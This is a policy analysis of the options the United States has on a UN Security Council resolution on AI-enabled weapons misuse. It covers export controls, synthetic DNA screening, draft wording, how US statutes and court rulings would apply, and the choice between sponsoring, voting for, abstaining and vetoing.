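The United States can issue a regulation faster than it can negotiate an international agreement. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military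 Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

Chip controls can slow the training of future frontier models abroad. They don't affect weights that a developer has already published, and hardly affect small biological design tools. They also apply equally to careful and careless foreign developers. The Commerce Department could change that by making safety tests a condition of some licences. This might work in countries that depend on American chips, but China is trying to build its own. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may buy under licence, though he thought its own chip industry was probably many years behind.

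The controls also strain relations with China, whose commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics. In an article for NTI, Paxton raises a more speculative danger. If Beijing sees the United States trying to keep China out of a technology that might threaten human survival, it could start to assume the worst about American intentions in other fields, including biological weapons. Paxton offers no evidence that China is reconsidering its own position on biological weapons, but the danger he describes is a reason to pair export controls with talks.

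Domestic law can reach foreign developers as well as American ones. Congress could require any foreign company that sells an AI service in the United States to test it, much as the European Union does with American companies. But this requirement would not cover models offered as free downloads, and users could get the same files from servers abroad.

Controls on physical goods are more useful against a foreign open-weight model, because a supplier that checks the customer and the order may stop an attacker whichever model gave the advice. The government's new rules on synthetic DNA therefore protect Americans even from models that Washington cannot regulate, as long as the attacker buys from a supplier the rules cover. An attacker can avoid the rules by ordering from a country that has none, so the United States would still need other governments to act.

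### Is the UN the wrong place to begin?

In August 2026, Lewis argued in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons were disconnected from reality. In his view, an agreement requires the main powers to perceive the same threat and agree that they must address it. It also requires few participants, because each additional one makes agreement harder. He concluded that the UN's diffuse membership makes it the wrong place to start.

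Lewis also warned that China might enter negotiations to slow the United States. He said that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. If a safeguards draft for AI defined frontier models by the computing power used in training, China could similarly propose a threshold slightly above what its own developers use. American companies would then have to test and limit their models, while cheaper Chinese models with similar abilities would be exempt.

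That is a good reason to distrust any threshold China suggests, but it applies equally to bilateral talks. Lewis himself says an agreement without China would have limited value, so Washington cannot avoid the risk by negotiating with fewer countries. A draft that covers only misuse largely avoids the risk because it sets no threshold for models.

Recent diplomacy supports his point about numbers. In November 2026, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains that the talks take place under a convention with 128 parties, any one of which can block a decision. One critic noted that states had been discussing the subject for 14 years.

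Fairly few states negotiate a Security Council resolution, but it can cover every state, so Lewis's objection to diffuse membership is much weaker against the Council than against the General Assembly or a new treaty conference. Russia is the harder problem in the Council. Lewis calls its thinking on AI unclear, and no procedure can avoid its veto.

His premise that China appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States also looks outdated, because the two governments announced their dialogue less than four weeks after he wrote. He could fairly answer that announcing talks is not the same as holding serious ones, and the uncertainty over the November session supports that answer.

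Lewis is less convincing when he plays down the threat. He says biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that they may infect the attacker. Those drawbacks may deter an army more than a sect or a lone scientist. He also writes that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. The salad bar seems to refer to a sect's 1984 salmonella poisoning in Oregon, but if the subway car refers to the Tokyo attack, that weapon was chemical. He also leaves out the 2001 anthrax letters, which are among the most relevant cases for a resolution about private attackers.

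#### What small formats leave out

A US–China agreement on AI would not bind other countries. An attacker could use a model from a third country, order DNA in a fourth and work in a fifth. Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear smuggling network similarly reached from Pakistan to Malaysia and Libya, and an agreement between the two leading nuclear powers of the day would not have required any of those countries to change its laws.

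The gap is widest for the specialised biological models that universities build, but it also matters for ordinary law enforcement. If a government has not criminalised a suspect's conduct, it may be unable to arrest the suspect or extradite them to the United States.

Talks in small formats may also lead back to the UN. China called its dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wants the UN to play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak. American officials who prefer bilateral talks because they fear drift may therefore be dealing with Chinese counterparts who want those talks as a route to the UN. The Center on International Cooperation similarly described the UN's universal processes as a place where coalitions and the US–China arrangement might eventually meet.

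### The options compared

The table includes the three possible drafts so an official can see what each would add. The entries on speed and burden are estimates.

| Option | States covered | Legal force | Speed | Burden on American firms | Effect on foreign open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two | None so far | Months, if the talks continue | Low, unless Congress requires incident reports | Possible if Chinese developers test before release |
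| AI verification for the BWC | Nearly all states | None until members agree | Years | Low for AI developers, unknown for biotechnology | None |
| Coalition like PSI | Volunteers, probably without China | Political promise, carried out under national law | Months | Low to moderate | Small, through websites that host models |
| Reinterpretation by the 1540 Committee | All UN members | Existing duties only | Before December 2027, if Russia agrees | None | Clarifies that misuse is a crime |
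| Export controls and domestic rules | United States, with effects abroad | Binding under American law | Days for some rules, longer for Congress | Moderate to high | Slows future models but not published ones |
| Misuse-only draft | All UN members | Binding | Months, if the permanent members agree | Almost none | Punishes misuse but does not limit models |
| Safeguards draft | All UN members | Binding | Probably a year or more | Low for large firms, uncertain for small ones | Potentially large before release, if governments enforce it |
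| Supervised draft | All UN members | Binding | Years | High | Potentially larger, if governments admit inspectors |

The misuse-only draft adds the least to what Washington could get by other means. National reports to the 1540 Committee could establish much of the same legal point, and controls on DNA and equipment would probably stop more attackers than the draft would. The draft would, however, give a clear order to governments that have not updated their laws, which American diplomats could cite when asking for an arrest or a new statute.

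Of the drafts and the alternatives in the table, only the safeguards and supervised drafts would legally oblige a foreign government to limit an open-weight model before its release. China's compliance would matter most, but Washington has the least power to enforce the duty there. If Beijing wanted its developers to remove dangerous abilities, the dialogue might be enough to settle how they should test for them. If Beijing did not want this, a binding resolution would give the United States stronger grounds for complaint but few ways to act on them. The legal duty would probably have more effect in smaller countries that have AI developers but no settled policy, and that care more about American or European opinion.

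Washington could also use the alternatives in sequence. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. If their officials first agreed on a short description of the misuse both governments want to punish, they could take it to Britain, France and Russia before the other ten members of the Council saw a draft. That would meet Lewis's demand to start small, and Washington would learn early if China intended to ask for access to American technology in return.

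## Wording, domestic law and the vote

A negotiator can make a draft much less burdensome for the United States by changing a few phrases, but every other country benefits from the same changes. For example, an exemption that protects the Pentagon also protects the Chinese and Russian armed forces. American courts would not enforce the resolution without a statute, so lawyers in Washington then need to find one for each remaining duty, and how the United States votes depends on what they find.

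### Phrases that move the American balance

#### How much each legislature decides

The phrase "appropriate effective laws", which the specimen drafts take from Resolution 1540, would let Congress keep its existing crimes and penalties, and no UN body could tell it that a prison sentence was too short. But a government with little interest in the subject could pass one vague article and report that it had complied. Negotiators can reduce this problem by listing what the law must cover, such as attempts, financing and knowingly helping. American law already punishes all of these, so the list would require almost no change from the United States and would give its diplomats something specific to request of other governments.

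Free speech needs separate protection because an AI system mostly supplies information. Resolution 1540 lets states act "in accordance with their national procedures", which covers how they make laws but not what their constitutions allow. The 1988 UN drug convention is a better model because it makes some duties subject to each country's "constitutional principles". That wording would protect the First Amendment, but a government whose leader decides what its constitution means could use it to justify doing nothing.

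Scientists would want their research protected too. When the U.S. Congress wrote the ban on biological weapons into criminal law, it added that it did not intend to restrict "peaceful scientific research or development". An American delegation could propose the same wording for AI.

The White House has, in effect, endorsed the word "knowingly" in the misuse-only draft. In March 2026 it asked Congress to stop American states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). If US negotiators gave up "knowingly" at the UN, they would expose developers to a liability that the White House wants to rule out at home.

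#### Whom the text leaves out

If the duties apply only to non-state actors, they do not cover government laboratories or the contractors who run many of them under official authority. This protects American biodefence, but it also leaves out a hostile government's weapons programme and makes it harder to deal with people who work closely with a state, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did. The loss is limited because the weapons treaties cover governments. In a safeguards draft, the limit would do little for American companies, because they are non-state actors.

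Officials may also want an explicit exclusion for military and intelligence programmes. It would protect classified models and the tests in which government scientists try to make a model give dangerous answers. But China could use the same exclusion to exempt a company's model from testing by calling it a military project. A carelessly worded exclusion would be worse, because exempting "military activities" from a resolution on biological weapons could seem to permit military work on those weapons.

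The exclusion should therefore be based on the purpose of the work instead of the organisation doing it. It could protect any defensive work that the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention allow. The misuse-only draft hardly needs such a clause, since it applies only to non-state actors, and asking for one would raise questions about what Washington wants to hide.

#### What companies must reveal

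A clause on trade secrets matters only if the resolution requires reporting. Such a clause could say that no state has to disclose model weights, source code or unpublished test results. This would protect the secrets of both American and Chinese companies, but other governments could not tell whether a reported test was serious or only a formality.

Negotiators could let governments withhold test results but require them to disclose which abilities the developer tested for, who ran the tests and whether an outsider checked them. That would reveal little to an attacker. A government could still lie, but it would have to lie about specific facts that a whistleblower or an intelligence service might contradict.

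#### How firmly and for how long

Changing "decides" to "calls upon" would turn a duty to test models into a recommendation, as long as the rest of the text and the record of the debate supported that reading. Congress would remain free to decide whether to require testing. But foreign governments would also no longer be obliged to restrain their developers, and that obligation is the main security argument for a safeguards draft.

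Softer wording can also influence later texts, because Council diplomats reuse phrases that members have accepted before. Security Council Report has compiled a preliminary collection of agreed language on technology. A recommendation that the United States accepts today could become the starting point for a firmer text.

If the duties in an AI resolution ended after seven years unless the Council renewed them, the United States could end its own obligations by vetoing the renewal. Without an expiry date, Russia or China could keep the duties in force by vetoing their repeal. The Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date, and the prospect of American and British vetoes kept them in place until 2003, years after France and Russia wanted to ease them.

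Russia could do the same, and might demand something for its consent each time. Slow governments could also wait for the deadline. Some have still not passed the export-control laws that Resolution 1540 required in 2004, so seven years might pass before many countries acted. Laws already adopted would remain in force after the expiry, however. A sensible compromise would let the rules on developers expire, since the technology changes quickly, and keep the criminal prohibitions permanent.

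### What American law already covers

Federal criminal law covers nearly everything in the misuse-only draft. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. The law also covers attempts, conspiracies, and acts abroad by or against an American national.

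The passage on assistance covers help to "a foreign state or any organization" but does not mention a lone individual. The general federal law on accomplices should fill most of that gap. Congress has also added offences over time, including, according to the U.S. Code, a separate one for the smallpox virus in December 2004, eight months after the Council adopted Resolution 1540.

A companion statute bans chemical weapons and covers anyone who helps another person violate the ban. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door, car and mailbox, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the statute to cover local assaults. A plot by a terrorist group would not raise the same doubt about what Congress meant.

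The U.S. Code's *Explosives and Other Dangerous Articles* (2022) criminalizes certain transactions in nuclear materials and participation in nuclear and other WMD threats to the United States. The Atomic Energy Act bans private possession of a nuclear weapon.

Another statute comes close to covering a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) reports that federal law bans teaching or distributing instructions for weapons of mass destruction if the offender intends them to be used in a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use them that way. A company whose model answers a deceptive stranger has neither that intent nor that knowledge. American law therefore fits the misuse-only draft if the draft includes the word "knowingly", but would probably fall short if it doesn't.

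#### The synthetic DNA rules of November 2026

None of the three specimen drafts mentions synthetic DNA, but a negotiator might add a duty for states to make suppliers screen DNA orders. The United States could not yet fully meet that duty.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the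 rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future administration can revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms from biosecurity experts who spoke to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that an attacker could buy many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only to new synthesizers, although many older ones are already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any.

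Congress could close the largest gap by covering every buyer. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, and NTI wants a combined version early in the next Congress. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

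Such a law might also achieve some of what a resolution would abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US conditions on market access could spread screening through economic incentives instead of multilateral diplomacy. Foreign suppliers would have to screen if they wanted American customers. A Council duty would still add something by covering suppliers that sold only to other countries, which the US law would not require to screen.

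#### Duties against statutes

| Duty in a draft | American law | Gap | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish private work on biological weapons | 18 U.S.C. 175 and related sections | None of substance | Nobody |
| Punish private work on chemical weapons | 18 U.S.C. 229 | None of substance | Nobody |
| Punish private work on nuclear weapons | 18 U.S.C. 831 and 832, Atomic Energy Act | None of substance | Nobody |
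| Punish knowing help, including instructions | The same laws, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), general law on accomplices | Unwitting help | Congress, if the text drops "knowingly" |
| Control exports of related technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and Commerce Department rules | Model weights not on the control list, published information | Commerce Department |
| Screen orders of synthetic DNA | National policy of November 2026 | Buyers without federal funds | Congress |
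| Require tests of frontier models | No federal statute, some state laws | Most of the duty | Congress |
| Limit dangerous abilities | No federal statute | The whole duty | Congress |
| Report to an international body or admit its inspectors | No statute for AI | The whole duty | Congress |

Title 18 of the US Code, which appears in the first four rows, contains most federal crimes. For the last row, Congress can use as a model the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law lets international inspectors into private plants but requires a warrant if the owner refuses.

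### Why American courts would not enforce a resolution

A Council decision can bind the United States under international law without becoming a law that American judges apply. The leading case on Council resolutions arose after the Council called on states in 1971 to avoid dealings that would imply recognition of South Africa's rule over Namibia. American officials nevertheless dealt with South Africa about importing sealskins from Namibia, and Charles Diggs, a congressman from Michigan, sued with others to stop them.

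In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington assumed that a UN Security Council resolution bound the United States but still ruled against Diggs. It held that the resolution was not self-executing, meaning that judges could not apply it until Congress passed a law to carry it out. The resolution's provisions addressed governments, gave individuals no rights and concerned foreign relations, which courts usually leave to the executive.

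The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas police had not told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row, that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of some fifty other Mexicans. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's decisions in cases to which the member is a party. The Supreme Court read these words as a promise of future action by the political branches, so the ruling did not bind Texas courts.

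President George W. Bush had also told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that a president cannot by himself turn an international duty of this kind into domestic law. Texas executed Medellín that August, which left the United States in breach of its obligation.

Article 25 of the Charter, under which members "agree to accept and carry out" Council decisions, uses language similar to that at issue in *Medellín*, although that case did not concern a Council decision. *Diggs* supports the same conclusion. If the United States voted for a safeguards draft, nobody could sue OpenAI or Google in an American court for violating it. Other governments could still accuse the United States of a breach, and would have a good case until Congress acted.

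### What a president can do alone

The UN Participation Act of 1945 gives the president some power to carry out Security Council decisions without a new statute. When the Council orders measures under Article 41 of the Charter, such as sanctions, Section 5 of the act lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications between foreign countries or their nationals and people under American jurisdiction. Wilful violations are crimes. President Lyndon Johnson used this power against Rhodesia in the 1960s.

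Congress can undo what a president does in this way. In 1971 it allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome despite the UN sanctions. Diggs sued over that too, and in 1972 the same appeals court agreed that the United States was breaking its Charter obligations but held that Congress had the power to break them.

For an AI resolution, section 5 would be most useful if the Council named a foreign company or trafficker and told states to cut off dealings with it. Section 5 is a poor basis for ordering a Californian developer to test a model before releasing it to Americans, because the power concerns foreign relations. A draft that cites Chapter VII without Article 41 would also let opponents argue that section 5 does not apply.

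Other statutes offer partial substitutes. The Commerce Department can change its export-control list without a vote in Congress. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. A reporting requirement is much easier to defend under that law than an order to remove a model's abilities. A new president can also easily revoke a predecessor's executive order, as Donald Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

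### Where Congress would have to act

The safeguards draft would require a federal statute, and Congress has spent more than a year arguing over the related question of whether federal law should override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. It had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December the President signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. EPIC argues that neither the President nor the Commission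 has that authority. The state laws on developers therefore remain in force unless a court or Congress displaces them.

This dispute affects the United Nations because other governments would hold the United States as a whole responsible, whichever American legislature had acted. Washington could cite California's law as partial compliance with a duty to test models. If Congress overrode that law without creating a federal duty, the United States would have less to cite. The White House proposed something close to this in March 2026, when it wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and called for a light national standard.

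The most relevant House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July, the bill would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed changes that would keep stricter state laws in force, but Obernolte had not agreed to them.

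Trahan's position is now the stronger one. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control in January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The President can still veto a bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

Even if Congress passed a bill, it might not satisfy the safeguards draft. An earlier proposal from Obernolte and Trahan would have made the largest developers publish safety plans, disclose what they tested before each release and pay for audits every six months. The safeguards draft would also require developers to remove dangerous abilities, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes no such rule in the proposal. The proposal's audit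 and disclosure rules would have expired after three years. If a Council duty had no end date, the United States would be in breach in the fourth year unless Congress renewed the rules.

The same proposal does define catastrophic risk in a way that negotiators could use. Broadband Breakfast reports that it treated a risk as catastrophic if a model could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction. A draft could combine that definition with "material help" to give national regulators a common starting point.

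### Sponsor, support, abstain or veto

The United States can choose between four positions once it knows the text and the state of its own law.

| Choice | What Washington gains | What it pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Control of the first text and its definitions | Concessions to other members, a visible change of policy, pressure to fund help abroad | Binding if nine members agree and no permanent member objects |
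| Vote for | Credit with allies and influence over amendments | A precedent it has endorsed, possible anger in Congress | Binding |
| Abstain | Some political distance | Less influence over how others read the text | Equally binding |
| Veto | No new duty | A public defence in the General Assembly, strain with allies, a grievance for rivals to use | No resolution |

#### Finding nine votes

If the United States sponsored a draft with British and French support, and Russia and China abstained, the draft would need the votes of six of the ten elected members. If the United States instead abstained with Russia and China on another country's draft, Britain and France would need seven elected members to vote with them. Four abstentions among the elected members would then defeat the draft without a veto, because it could get at most eight of the nine votes required.

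Any vote count made in December 2026 will soon be out of date because Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia leave the Council at the end of the month. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay for another year. Denmark and Greece joined the statement on AI and security in December 2025, while Pakistan complained about export-control groups, so the change in membership could help or hurt a draft.

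Under the Council's rules, any member can have the paragraphs of a draft resolution voted on separately unless the original sponsor objects. The United States could use this rule to vote for the criminal prohibitions and veto a paragraph on inspections. A sponsor that wanted to keep the text whole would object, but would have to explain why it preferred no resolution to a narrower one.

#### The price of a yes

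Sponsorship gives Washington the best chance to protect its wording, as in 2004, but a sponsor that wants the resolution adopted also has to make concessions. China might ask for a paragraph on access to technology. Congress was considering new limits on chip sales for the annual defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties supported them. A new statute might contradict almost any promise diplomats made on access within weeks of their making it.

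A vote in favour can cause trouble at home even when the text is sound. In July 2015 the Obama administration voted for the resolution endorsing the nuclear agreement with Iran while Congress was still reviewing the agreement, although the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had asked it to wait. Trump left the agreement in 2018, but the resolution stayed in force. An administration that wants a lasting position on AI should brief the relevant committees before it instructs its UN mission to vote.

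However it votes, the United States can state on the record how it interprets the text. It could say that a company does not "knowingly" help a user who has deceived it, that existing American statutes satisfy the resolution's criminal-law requirements, and that "calls upon" creates no obligation. Other governments need not agree, but the statement would become part of the discussions that courts and lawyers consult.

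#### Why an abstention gives limited cover

In March 2024 the United States abstained on a Security Council resolution that demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, and its ambassador called the resolution non-binding. UN officials and several Council members disagreed. The United States could have vetoed the resolution but let it pass, and then had to argue about what it required.

Abstaining on an AI resolution would make most sense if the duties were tolerable and the administration mainly objected to the Security Council's role. It would be a poor choice if lawyers had found a duty that the United States could not perform, because the United States would be in breach just as if it had voted yes.

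#### What follows a veto

A General Assembly resolution of April 2022, which the United States co-sponsored, requires the Assembly's president to convene a debate within ten working days of any veto. It also invites the Council to report beforehand and lets the country that cast the veto speak first. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto, but it can adopt a recommendation on the same subject, and the United States could lose that vote as heavily as it lost the one on the scientific panel on AI.

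In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft against placing nuclear weapons and other WMD in orbit, while thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. Russia argued, among other things, that an existing treaty already banned such placement, and the American ambassador asked what Russia might be hiding. If the United States vetoed a misuse-only draft because existing law already covered the subject, it would be making a similar argument, and Russia or China could ask the United States the same question.

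The United States could answer the charge more easily if the draft it vetoed provided for inspectors. It could point to its own criminal laws, publish a text without inspectors and offer to vote for it the same day. An early, private veto threat might secure that narrower text without a public dispute.

### Mistakes and their signs

An official can accept a duty that no agency is able to enforce. A clearance memo points to this problem when it names an office but no statute, budget or penalty. CAISI's work with the companies is voluntary, though it might seem the obvious agency to enforce a testing duty. The Obernolte and Trahan proposal would have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years, which gives some idea of what it lacks now. The synthetic DNA policy has a similar weakness. It relies on the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards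 and test suppliers, but only as far as money allows. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* the institute had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the funds.

Officials may also mistake good behaviour for legal compliance. The answer to "Does American law require this?" is no if the memo can cite only the White House Accord or a company's own framework.

A delegation that has spent weeks removing inspections from the draft may stop reading the milder paragraphs. Problems in those paragraphs tend to start with a harmless-looking verb, such as a request that the 1540 Committee "develop" guidance on models, or with a sentence about fair access to technology that was added late. Someone who did not negotiate the text should read the final version from the beginning and mark every verb again.

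American negotiators should be suspicious of exemptions that a rival supports too eagerly. If Russia proposes a wider military exemption than the Pentagon requested, for example, they should ask which Russian laboratories it would cover.

The last mistake is to ignore how long Congress may take to legislate. If the US mission promises a new federal law within a year, it is relying on a Congress that has not yet passed one on frontier models. In that case, the draft should give states longer to comply, or the United States should wait to vote for it until the President has signed the law.
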